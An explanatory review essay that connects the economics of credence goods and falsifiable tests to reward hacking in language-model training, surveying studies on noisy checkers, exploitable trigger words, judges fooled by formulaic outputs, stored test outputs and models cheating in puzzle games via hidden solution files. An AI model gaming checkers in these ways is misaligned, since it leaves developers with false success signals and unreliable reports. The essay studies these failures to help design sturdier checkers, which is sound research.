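*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for purchases whose quality is expensive to judge even after use. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying and taste wine afterwards, but a driver whose car runs again still can't tell whether it needed the repair. Career advice is similar. If the pharmacist becomes a teacher, even an interview five years later can't show how staying would have gone.

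Darby and Karni argued in 1973 that sellers would keep prescribing unnecessary services even in a competitive market. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the argument relies on the seller knowing better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and on it being cheaper for one seller to do both the diagnosis and the repair. Darby and Karni had no formal model, and later models reached conflicting results.

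Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace many of the conflicts to different assumptions about what the customer can check. Suppose a customer pays only if the car runs and cannot see what the mechanic did. A dishonest mechanic will then make a small repair and charge for a large one, since making a large repair the car doesn't need would only add to the mechanic's costs. Now suppose the customer asks to see the replaced parts. The mechanic can no longer charge for work that never happened, but may replace parts that were fine if large repairs are more profitable. The extra check may make things worse overall, because charging for work that wasn't done only moves money from customer to mechanic, while unneeded repairs waste parts and labour.

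Markets can still keep experts honest under some conditions. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, customers must be alike, going to a second expert after a diagnosis must cost too much to be worthwhile, and customers must either be able to verify which repair they got or have legal protection against an inadequate one. Sellers then have a reason to set prices at which they gain nothing from the wrong repair. In Chiu and Karni's model, where customers differ in patience and in how costly they find a second opinion, and garages differ in queue length, some fraud always remains.

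Field evidence suggests that sellers cheat more when buyers know less. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Part of that difference could arise because doctors' families are healthier or more wary of surgery. Chiu and Karni describe a field experiment with taxis in Athens that tested the effect of buyers' apparent knowledge more directly. Drivers took passengers who seemed to know less about the best route on significantly longer detours.

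### Tests that someone can falsify at a price

So far, polish and cheating have earned points at a fixed rate. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study a test whose input someone can falsify at a cost that grows with the size of the lie. They mention car makers who installed devices that lowered emissions only during official testing. The regulator knows that makers may cheat and designs the test accordingly.

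Suppose approval is worth 1 to a carmaker and each point of falsification costs 0.25. Cars with a true value of 0 or more meet the legal limit. If the regulator passes every car that measures at least 0, the maker of a car at −1 can fake one point for 0.25 and profit. If the regulator instead requires a measurement of 4, a car just below 0 needs more than four points of falsification, which costs more than approval is worth. A car at 1 needs only three points, which cost 0.75, so its maker still profits. Every good car passes and no bad one does, although most of the good cars pass by cheating. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification.

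The trick works only if the scale goes high enough. If measurements can't go above 3, falsifying a car's measurement from just below 0 to the top costs about 0.75, which leaves its maker a gain of 0.25. The best test then gives such a car about a one-in-four chance of approval without falsification, which removes the maker's reason to cheat but lets some bad cars through. If falsification is cheaper still, the best test must also reject some good cars. If it is free, the regulator learns nothing from the test unless falsification can be detected separately.

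The test therefore doesn't have to be expensive for everyone. It works well when sellers of bad cars would have to spend much more to pass it than sellers of good ones. A strict answer format may work in a similar way if a model that has solved the problem can meet it easily and one that is guessing can't. If a guessing model can meet it just as easily, a stricter format only adds work for both.

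Repeated testing can also encourage cheating. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer who tests someone on probation and cannot commit to future tests. To deter manipulation, the employer has to limit how intensively they test, presumably because the person has more to gain from cheating on a more decisive test. The employer either makes the right decision after an expensive delay or decides immediately and risks a mistake.

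### From effort to attempts

The student, the mechanic and the car maker are all assumed to know their options and choose the best one. Kleinberg and Raghavan state this assumption and suggest studying people with behavioural biases. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes it by letting people misunderstand the scoring rule or how their actions affect their score. These people still choose according to what they believe. Training involves no such choice, because it reinforces whichever accepted answers the policy happens to give.

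This makes it important to keep two units of cost apart. Effort is the work that goes into one answer, such as the length of its reasoning. Attempts are the number of answers that the policy has to produce, on average, before it first earns a reward for an answer of a given kind. If the policy gives that kind of answer with probability $f$ and the checker accepts it with probability $a$, then

$$\text{attempts} = \frac{1}{f \cdot a}$$

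The two units can rank the same answers in opposite orders, as in this invented case of a coding task:

| Kind of answer | Length in words | How often the policy gives it | How often it passes | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right program | 2,000 | 1 in 10 | always | 10 |
| Plausible wrong program | 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10 | 20 |
| Short trick that makes the tests report success | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | always | 1,000,000 |

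The trick takes a hundredth of the effort of writing the right program, so anyone who knew about it and wanted only the reward would use it. But the policy would need 100,000 times as many attempts to produce it. DeepSeek-AI sampled 512 answers per training step, and at that rate the trick would first appear after about 2,000 steps, while right programs would earn rewards from the first step. Suppose instead that earlier training has led the policy to try the trick in one answer out of five. The trick then takes five attempts, half as many as the right program, although it requires the same effort as before.

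Effort affects the reward directly only if developers penalise long answers or cut them off. Otherwise an accepted answer of 20 words earns as much as one of 2,000. But effort also affects the reward indirectly, because longer chains of reasoning offer more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 50-step solution correctly in about one attempt in 13, and a 100-step solution in about one in 169. An answer that only has to look right doesn't need every step to be correct. This difference is probably the main reason the economists' cost ratio applies to training at all, and it suggests that faking gains an advantage as problems get longer.

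The effort a task would take a person is a poor guide to either unit. A person would need an afternoon to invent forty plausible references for a report, so readers may take a long list as a sign of real work. But a language model may produce the same list on its first attempt.

The economic models also fit graded scores better than a simple pass or fail. Suppose, in the case of the hurried reader without audits, that a policy's reports contain between two and four units of polish out of ten. They score between 16 and 17 points, and training reinforces those above the average, which have more polish. The next reports vary around a slightly higher level of polish, and the process repeats. The policy can approach the consultant's choice of ten units without ever comparing it with honest work, and without having produced such a report at the start. If the reader only passed reports with at least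 19 points, none of the early reports would be rewarded, so training could not increase polish gradually in this way.

A wrong answer can pass even if nobody wrote it to fool the checker. Reddy M and Karmakar prompted a language model to write programs that would deceive another model acting as judge, but this did not raise the judge's scores. When they instead searched through programs that a model had written honestly, they found some whose scores from the judge exceeded their results on real tests by 0.53. Someone who only tests a checker by asking a model to cheat may therefore overestimate how hard it is to make a wrong answer pass.

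Computational soundness applies to training without these complications. Micali's bound covers every prover that consults the random function a limited number of times, whether it produces false proofs deliberately or by chance. If a training run sampled a billion false proofs with $k = 100$ in the simplified construction, the chance that any of them passed would be less than one in 10^21.

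## What a fallible checker does to training

Since most checkers have no bound like Micali's, some wrong answers will earn rewards during training. Training can still improve the policy. In the earlier group of eight answers, the checker rejected most of the wrong ones. The average advantage was +0.60 for right answers and −0.36 for wrong ones, so on balance the group moved the policy towards right answers.

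Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this kind of calculation into an equation for a whole training run. They assume the checker accepts each right answer with one fixed probability and each wrong answer with another.

### When all wrong answers are equally likely to pass

Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to a question, $T$ the checker's true positive rate and $F$ its false positive rate. The result depends mainly on the difference between the two rates, which statisticians call Youden's index:

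$$J = T - F$$

A perfect checker has $J = 1$. A checker that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has $J = 0$, and one that prefers wrong answers has a negative $J$. The derivation has four steps:

1. The checker accepts a share $q = T(1-p) + Fp = T - Jp$ of all answers. Since rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$.
2. The average advantage of a right answer is $(T-q)/\sigma = Jp/\sigma$. For a wrong answer it is $(F-q)/\sigma = -J(1-p)/\sigma$. The two differ by $J/\sigma$.
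3. A model turns internal scores into probabilities. If $z$ is the score of "wrong" relative to "right", then $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes $z$ by $-\eta\,p(1-p)J/\sigma$ on average.
4. A small change in $z$ changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much.

Together, these steps give

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The share of wrong answers, $p$, falls if $J$ is positive, grows if $J$ is negative, and drifts only by chance if $J$ is zero. It changes slowly when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, because there are then few contrasting answers to compare. If the policy never gives a right answer, $p$ stays at 1, however good the checker is.

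As long as $J$ stays positive, the checker's errors slow training but do not change its final result. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a checker at $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. The final result does change if developers penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model, as many do. The share of wrong answers then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and it is higher when $J$ is lower.

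To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program against its tests, then changed some verdicts at random to produce the error rates they wanted. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the average of five runs for each setting after 1,410 training steps.

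| J | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Results in every row changed in the predicted direction. The runs were too short to show whether training with the noisy checkers would eventually have matched training with the perfect one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open. Part of the collapse in the last row may come from programs that exceeded the length limit and automatically scored zero.

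The equation explains why the two checkers with $J = 0.3$ did not do equally well. At the model's initial accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.19 for the strict checker and 0.44 for the lenient one, so the model should initially learn more than twice as fast with the strict checker.

The experiment could not test the assumption behind the equation, because the wrong programs that passed were chosen at random, so no style of wrong program was more likely to pass than any other.

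### Three kinds of answer

Real checkers accept some wrong answers much more readily than others. The following numbers are invented to illustrate what this can do:

| Kind of answer | Share at the start | How often the checker accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary wrong | 88% | 5% |
| Polished wrong | 2% | 95% |

The checker accepts 7% of all wrong answers, so $J$ starts at 0.83. The number of attempts also favours honesty, because the policy needs about 11 per accepted right answer and 53 per accepted polished one, nearly five times as many.

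With more than two kinds of answer, we can use the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing types in a population. If $s_i$ is the share of kind $i$ and $a_i$ is how often the checker accepts it, then

$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = \eta\,s_i\,\frac{a_i - q}{\sigma}$$

A kind of answer becomes more common if the checker accepts it more often than the average answer. Rad and colleagues derive this rule for training that limits how much each step can change the policy. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of language models as judges, states the same rule and adds that once one pattern fills most of a group, only a pattern that the judge accepts even more often can displace it.

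In the solution, each share is proportional to $s_i(0)\,e^{a_i\tau}$, where $\tau$ is training time rescaled by $\eta$ and $\sigma$. The last column shows what the share of right answers would be if the checker accepted every right answer instead of 90% of them.

| τ | Right | Ordinary wrong | Polished wrong | J | All answers accepted | Right, if always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 88% | 2% | 0.83 | 15% | 10% |
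| 3 | 52% | 36% | 12% | 0.62 | 60% | 59% |
| 7.35 | 77% | 1% | 22% | 0.00 | 90% | 87% |
| 20 | 65% | 0% | 35% | −0.05 | 92% | 93% |
| 60 | 20% | 0% | 80% | −0.05 | 94% | 99% |
| 100 | 3% | 0% | 97% | −0.05 | 95% | over 99% |

At first, right and polished answers both replace ordinary wrong ones. As the ordinary ones disappear, polished answers make up a growing share of the remaining wrong answers, and the false positive rate climbs from 7% towards 95%. $J$ reaches zero when there are 17 polished answers for every ordinary wrong one. The share of right answers peaks at that point, at 77%, and then declines. The checker stays the same throughout and the average reward keeps rising, so a developer watching only the reward would see nothing wrong.

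If the checker accepts every right answer, $J$ never falls below 0.05, and polished answers spread to about 13% before dying out. Rejecting even one right answer in ten changes this outcome, because it makes polished answers the most likely to pass.

How long the takeover lasts depends on the training method. Without a limit on each step, the original equation applies, and its extra factor makes rare kinds of answer gain more slowly. With the same starting numbers, right answers then pass 90% early on, and polished ones need hundreds of times as long to overtake them. Most training runs would end long before that. A developer can therefore use a positive $J$ at the start to predict which way accuracy will move first, but whether the later decline matters depends partly on the length of the run.

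### Errors that the policy cannot aim for

In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that the effect of a checker's errors depends less on how common they are than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. Random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can stall it or destroy abilities the model already had. They also describe a third group, errors that follow a pattern the policy can't exploit, which erode accuracy gradually or do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), for example, leaky test suites raised training reward by 8.37 points but left a gap of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

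The survey's evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and the models seldom had more than 32 billion parameters. Most tasks were mathematical, and several central results rest on a single run.

The best-known result on random errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the verdicts on randomly chosen questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned the reward. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% under correct verdicts. With 50% reversed, training failed. Both results fit the equation, since $J$ is 0.2 at 40% and zero at 50%. The policy had no way to identify the reversed questions, so no way of answering earned more reward on average than answering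 correctly.

Another experiment in the same study makes this result less reassuring. Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the solutions became so long that they hit the length limit without reaching an answer. They infer that the model had already learned to reason and that training mainly brought out this ability. If so, its tolerance of bad verdicts reflects its existing ability as much as the nature of the errors.

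Gupta and Joshi report a similar puzzle. Random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One competing explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

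Other models and training setups tolerate random errors less well. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study in the survey, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. That study penalised the policy for moving away from its starting point, which should lower the final accuracy according to Rad and colleagues' analysis, but it also left out a standard safeguard against large updates.

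It may also matter whether the errors affect whole questions or single answers. Lv and colleagues expected errors on single answers to do little harm, but Gupta and Joshi cite a later experiment in which reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by at most 2.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and exploitable errors on a task where they always knew the truth. Two models learned to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The checker was perfect except for one error that the researchers had planted. Random errors depended only on whether the answer was right, while the others depended on something in the answer that the policy could learn to produce or avoid. After 500 steps,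 the models gave the right answer this often:

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21% | 16% |
| None | 86% | 94% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82% | 87% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64% | 54% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 1% | 2% |

A checker that accepted a random half of all wrong answers did far less damage than one that accepted a single word. When the checker accepted near misses, accuracy improved and then stalled. By about step 50 nearly every answer passed, so training had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

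The two trigger words had different effects because models learned a different habit with each. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of an otherwise ordinary calculation. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output containing an arbitrary number.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing the trigger. A negative average means such answers are worse than the rest. They then trained OLMo3-7B with each of 51 three-word triggers. Common triggers with a negative average led to collapse, and those with a positive average led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative average mostly faded away. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" both had an average of about −0.13, but the first appeared in 12.8% of initial answers and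 the second in 5.9%. Accuracy ended at 2% after training with the first and 89% after training with the second.

Under the replicator equation, both triggers would eventually win, since the checker always accepted answers containing them. The slower version may explain why the rare trigger lost. Right answers earned more reward in total, so they could crowd it out before it spread. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as well as it would have from a perfect checker.

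Lowering the chance that a trigger works also helped. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, the models no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, they stopped exploiting it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This fits the idea that, for training to favor a kind of wrong answer, it has to pass more often than the answers it competes with, which here included right answers that always passed.

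A checker with a lower error rate can still produce worse training results. Egashira and colleagues narrowed the near-miss rule so that it accepted errors only on one side of the true value. The checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that the one-sided rule taught the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

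Models also learned to get around wrongful rejections. One checker rejected every answer in English, including correct ones. Qwen3-1.7B started answering in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B repeated English words until the language-detection software misidentified the language. Accuracy rose later than usual, but it still rose because the models had to be right to earn the reward.

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the flawed checker with a perfect one on some steps. Using the perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to get training past most plateaus, but it only slowed the collapse caused by "python". Preventing that collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted every answer and gave no training signal, so all further progress came from the steps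 with the perfect checker.

The general pattern held across three repetitions and in a 32-billion-parameter model. It held less consistently in the instruction-tuned model, which usually collapsed under the near-miss rule instead of reaching a plateau.

The survey describes similar failures with checkers that nobody had sabotaged. One policy was trained against a language model checker that was easily swayed by the opening of an answer, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

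### What training on one question does to another

The equations so far treat each question separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the checker always accepts right answers and also one kind of wrong answer. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of right answers to these wrong ones never changes. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this result as its baseline and shows how shared parameters make the ratio change.

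They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each. In one version, every problem had its own accepted wrong answer. In another, all 64 problems had the same one. The checker's error rate was the same in both versions. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, that share, averaged over ten runs, fell to 2.5% when the wrong answers differed and rose to 16% when they were the same. The models were right 97% and 84% of the time, respectively.

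When the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, its rejections on the other 63 make that answer less likely everywhere. This doesn't happen when it accepts the answer on all 64. The difference between the two cases disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. The result for the common wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56% between runs, and with larger training steps the wrong share rose by 60 points on average. A polished style, a stock opening or an empty reply would be more like the common wrong answer than the separate ones, because the same trick can work on many questions.

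Shared parameters can even make accuracy fall while $J$ is positive. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, trained a small model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint always passed. Right answers always passed too, so $J$ could never be negative. By the end of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% of answers were right. Because copying passed on every prompt, training on each prompt probably strengthened copying on all the others.

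In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues also varied the initial share of accepted answers that were wrong. At 10%, accuracy rose with the reward. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

A developer cannot tell from the training record which of these things is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that even a complete log of answers, verdicts and updates would look the same if every accepted answer were right. To estimate $J$, the developer therefore needs to check some of the accepted answers by a method other than the checker.

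## Predicting which wrong answer training finds

Checking accepted answers by a second method can show a developer that a policy has started to exploit the checker, but by then part of the training run is wasted. A checker may have many more weaknesses than a developer has time to fix, so it would help to predict which wrong answer the policy will come to rely on.

The number of attempts offers a way to predict this. Its inverse is the exposure of a kind of wrong answer, which is how often the starting policy gives it ($f$) multiplied by how often the checker accepts it ($a$):

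$$\text{exposure} = f \cdot a$$

Multiplying the exposure by the number of answers in a training step gives the number of rewards this kind of answer earns per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, a trick that appears in 2% of answers and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. A trick that always passes but appears in only 0.2% of answers earns about half a reward per step.

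### Fourteen tricks and seven judges

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested whether exposure predicts which trick a policy exploits first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a judge, a second language model that compared each answer with the known result. Earlier research had found 14 kinds of empty or formulaic output that contain no mathematics but that such judges sometimes accept. Lyu and colleagues took one example of each kind and measured how often each judge accepted it on 471 problems.

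The model produced such outputs by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given less than 0.03 rewards per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing about a quarter of these with the 14 patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every pattern had each dose once. Without the rotation, the patterns that the policy gave most often might also have been the ones that judges accepted most often, making the two influences impossible to separate.

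The 36 main runs each lasted 300 steps. Of these, 24 covered every combination of four judges, two sets of questions (hard and easy) and three starting policies. Another nine tested whether the findings carried over to three further judges on the hard questions, and three control runs used policies without planted patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that kind that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive tests.

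This happened in 12 runs, and in all of them the pattern that the policy exploited first had the highest exposure. It had the highest false positive rate in only six runs and was the starting policy's most frequent pattern in only two. In five runs it ranked first on neither factor and could be identified only by their product.

Exposure also predicted the timing. Before a pattern took off, it had usually earned a few hundred rewards (between 234 and 804). If a takeoff needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the wait. The fitted curve for the step $t$ at which a pattern with $x$ rewards per step takes off comes close to this:

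$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

A pattern that starts with two rewards per step should take off around step 138, and one that starts with four around step 68.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to its safety. One judge was a fine-tuned version of another and graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%). But on hard questions, all three starting policies exploited the fine-tuned judge, while only one exploited the original.

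Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training in ten further runs. For six of these, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either the false positive rate or the frequency predicted the other. Training found the pattern that exposure predicted all six times. The takeoffs fell within the predicted range of steps, but about a third earlier than the central estimate.

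The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern blocked. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of them, and the false positive rate did so in none. In the run where exposure failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so training rewarded the pattern only slightly more than an average answer.

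Exposure describes the starting policy, so it is less useful for predicting what happens later. In six runs, a second pattern took off after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second more often than the first. Three of these later patterns began with only 0.9 to 1.5 rewards per step, less than any pattern that took off first, but had replaced the first pattern by the end. In another run, the pattern that could have taken over had already vanished from the policy's answers, so the first one stayed. A developer who fixes only the loophole with the highest exposure may therefore only delay the problem. In two of the four runs with a blocked pattern, the researchers had blocked the original winner, and another pattern took off 10 or 20 steps later than the winner had.

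All 12 main runs with exploitation started from the same three policies, and the study used only one small model. The method also requires a list of tricks to look for, so it can't measure the exposure of a trick nobody has thought of.

### A trick that works on every question

These results rank tricks against each other, but they do not show when a trick will beat honest solving. Exposure would be misleading for that comparison. Before the planting, the model solved 16.6% of the hard questions, which corresponds to about 42 rewards per step for right answers. In the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern that took off started with only 3.2 to 4.6 rewards per step. If exposure also determined whether a trick beats honest solving, honest solving would have won easily.

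A likely explanation is that the same trick can earn reward on every question, whereas an answer such as "42" may be right for one problem and useless for the next. The policy can also try to solve every problem, but on the hard questions such attempts succeeded only about one time in six, while the judges accepted the winning tricks 61% to 90% of the time.

The replicator equation shows why such a trick may take over even if it starts out rare. Suppose honest attempts pass 20% of the time and a trick passes 90% of the time. A trick that begins in one answer out of 100 makes up half of all answers after 6.6 units of training time. If it begins in one out of 1,000, this takes 9.9 units, so being ten times rarer makes the wait only one and a half times as long. In reality, honest attempts also improve during training, and the trick stops gaining on them if their pass rate catches up. The outcome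 depends on whether that happens before the trick takes over.

Rarity mattered more in the runs above, where a trick with a tenth of the exposure should take about ten times as long. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a report from the model-training company Prime Intellect, describes a result between the two. A one-billion-parameter Llama model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward secretly favoured one word. The prompt set no other conditions, so the word had little competition.

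| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word at the start | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |

"Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but needed only seven more steps. Even "Tuesday", which has no natural place in such a story, had reached 47.7% by step 100. The three lowest rates are consistent with one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories, so they are probably rough estimates. The results still suggest that a rare trick mostly just takes longer to learn, provided that the policy produces it at least occasionally and the run is long enough.

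A trick may spread because it works on many questions. Li and colleagues' multiplication problems support this on a tiny scale, since a wrong answer survived training much better when the checker accepted it on all 64 problems. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) is the closest test with language models. It collected 325 training runs in which two models solved programming problems and could also cheat. Policies that cheated more at the start did not always take less time to reach the point where half their answers were cheats.

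Deng and colleagues then built a simulator of training. For each problem, it tracks the shares of right answers, cheats and other answers, and estimates how a reward on that problem changes these shares on all the others. They fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict when cheating would become dominant in eight training setups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median step at which this happened were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each setup were off by 23.5%, because runs of the same setup vary a lot.

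In one version of the task, a program only had to handle the examples printed in the problem to pass. Some programs passed because a flawed method happened to work on those examples, and others because they stored the expected outputs. Among the programs that passed only the examples, flawed methods were relatively common and stored outputs were much rarer, yet stored outputs eventually dominated training. This fits the explanation, because storing the outputs works on any problem, while a flawed method passes only by luck.

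A direct test would compare how far a rewarded trick and a rewarded right answer each spread to other questions. The simulator includes both effects, but Deng and colleagues report only how cheating spreads. So the explanation is plausible and has some support, but these experiments do not establish it.

### When being right gets harder

The comparisons so far varied the trick and kept the questions equally hard. Faking also becomes easier relative to answering correctly when right answers get harder to produce and faking stays as easy as before. Lyu and colleagues came close to isolating this change by comparing hard questions, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, with easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. The judges accepted the planted patterns 14.7% of the time on both.

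In each of twelve pairs of runs, the only difference was that one run used hard questions and the other used easy ones. In seven pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard questions and none on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. A pattern that started with 1.9 rewards per step could spread on hard questions, but even patterns that started with 9.4 failed to spread on easy ones.

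The likely reason is that training reinforces a trick only if it passes more often than the average answer. Take a trick that passes 60% of the time. On hard questions, where perhaps 20% of all answers pass, its average advantage is +1.0. On easy questions, where 65% pass, it is −0.1, so training discourages the trick even though the judge accepts it just as often. The researchers multiplied this advantage by how often the policy gave each pattern. The resulting score separated exploited patterns from unexploited ones slightly better than exposure did, and unlike exposure, it accounts for honest success. However, the hard and easy questions came from different mixes of sources, so they may have differed in more than difficulty.

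Easy tasks do not protect against every kind of trick. Prime Intellect also had the model write short texts under up to nine conditions, such as using no commas, with a hidden bonus for the word "silver". When a text had to meet all nine conditions to score, which the model almost never managed, "silver" appeared in half the texts after 38 steps. When the conditions were trivial, this took 47 or 51 steps. It took longest, 58 and 77 steps, when the model could steadily improve at the visible task. In all these runs, a text could both meet the conditions and earn the bonus. Once every text met the conditions, only the bonus made their scores differ. In the maths runs, by contrast, a trick replaced the right answer and could earn no more than it.

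Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied difficulty in finished models. They gave models descriptions of toy trains heading east or west and asked for a general rule that explained the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary checker only tested whether the answer sorted the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without finding any rule.

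To catch this, the researchers made a copy of each problem that renamed every train and car but kept their colours and other properties. The red-car rule still works on the copy, but a list of the old names doesn't. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original and failed on the copy, so a checker that tests both rejects all of these shortcuts.

Across all models, Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels of difficulty and 458 in the ten harder ones. About three quarters of them came from one small model, GPT-5 Nano, but the combined count for the other models also rose, from a handful in the easier levels to more than 120 in the harder ones. For each group of five levels, the table shows how often three models found a real rule and, after the slash, how often they took a shortcut.

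| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 99% / 0% | 74% / 15% | 12% / 59% | 3% / 74% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0.4% | 74% / 9% | 44% / 24% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 99% / 0% | 68% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 2% / 0% |

The harder problems were about as difficult for OLMo-3 32B as for GPT-5 Nano, but OLMo-3 32B never took a shortcut, so difficulty alone is not enough to cause shortcuts. A later version, OLMo-3.1, had more reinforcement learning and took 13 shortcuts. The tested models without reinforcement learning on checkable tasks took none, though the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

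GPT-5 Mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer. At low effort it took none, although it solved only 8% of the hardest problems. At medium effort it took 32, and at high effort more than 80. Helff and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning lets a model search through more strategies, including ones that exploit the checker. Finding a shortcut may therefore take considerable effort, even if using it takes little.

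The researchers also trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, one with each checker. Under the ordinary checker, the rewards for the original and renamed problems rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a ten-point scale. The copy trained on renamed problems showed almost no gap throughout. With only one run of each kind, the size of the gap is uncertain, but they changed only the checker.

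In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied both how hard it was to solve a task and how hard it was to cheat. Five models played puzzle games such as Wordle, where the player guesses a secret word, with access to a simulated file system that offered ways to cheat. When the researchers made the games harder, for example by cutting the number of guesses from six to two, most models cheated more. When they hid the solution file deeper among other files, and finally encrypted it, the models cheated less. Two of the five models always cheated if the prompt told them where the solution was, and never cheated if it didn't. The researchers tested finished models, so the results show how often a model uses a shortcut, not what further training would reinforce.

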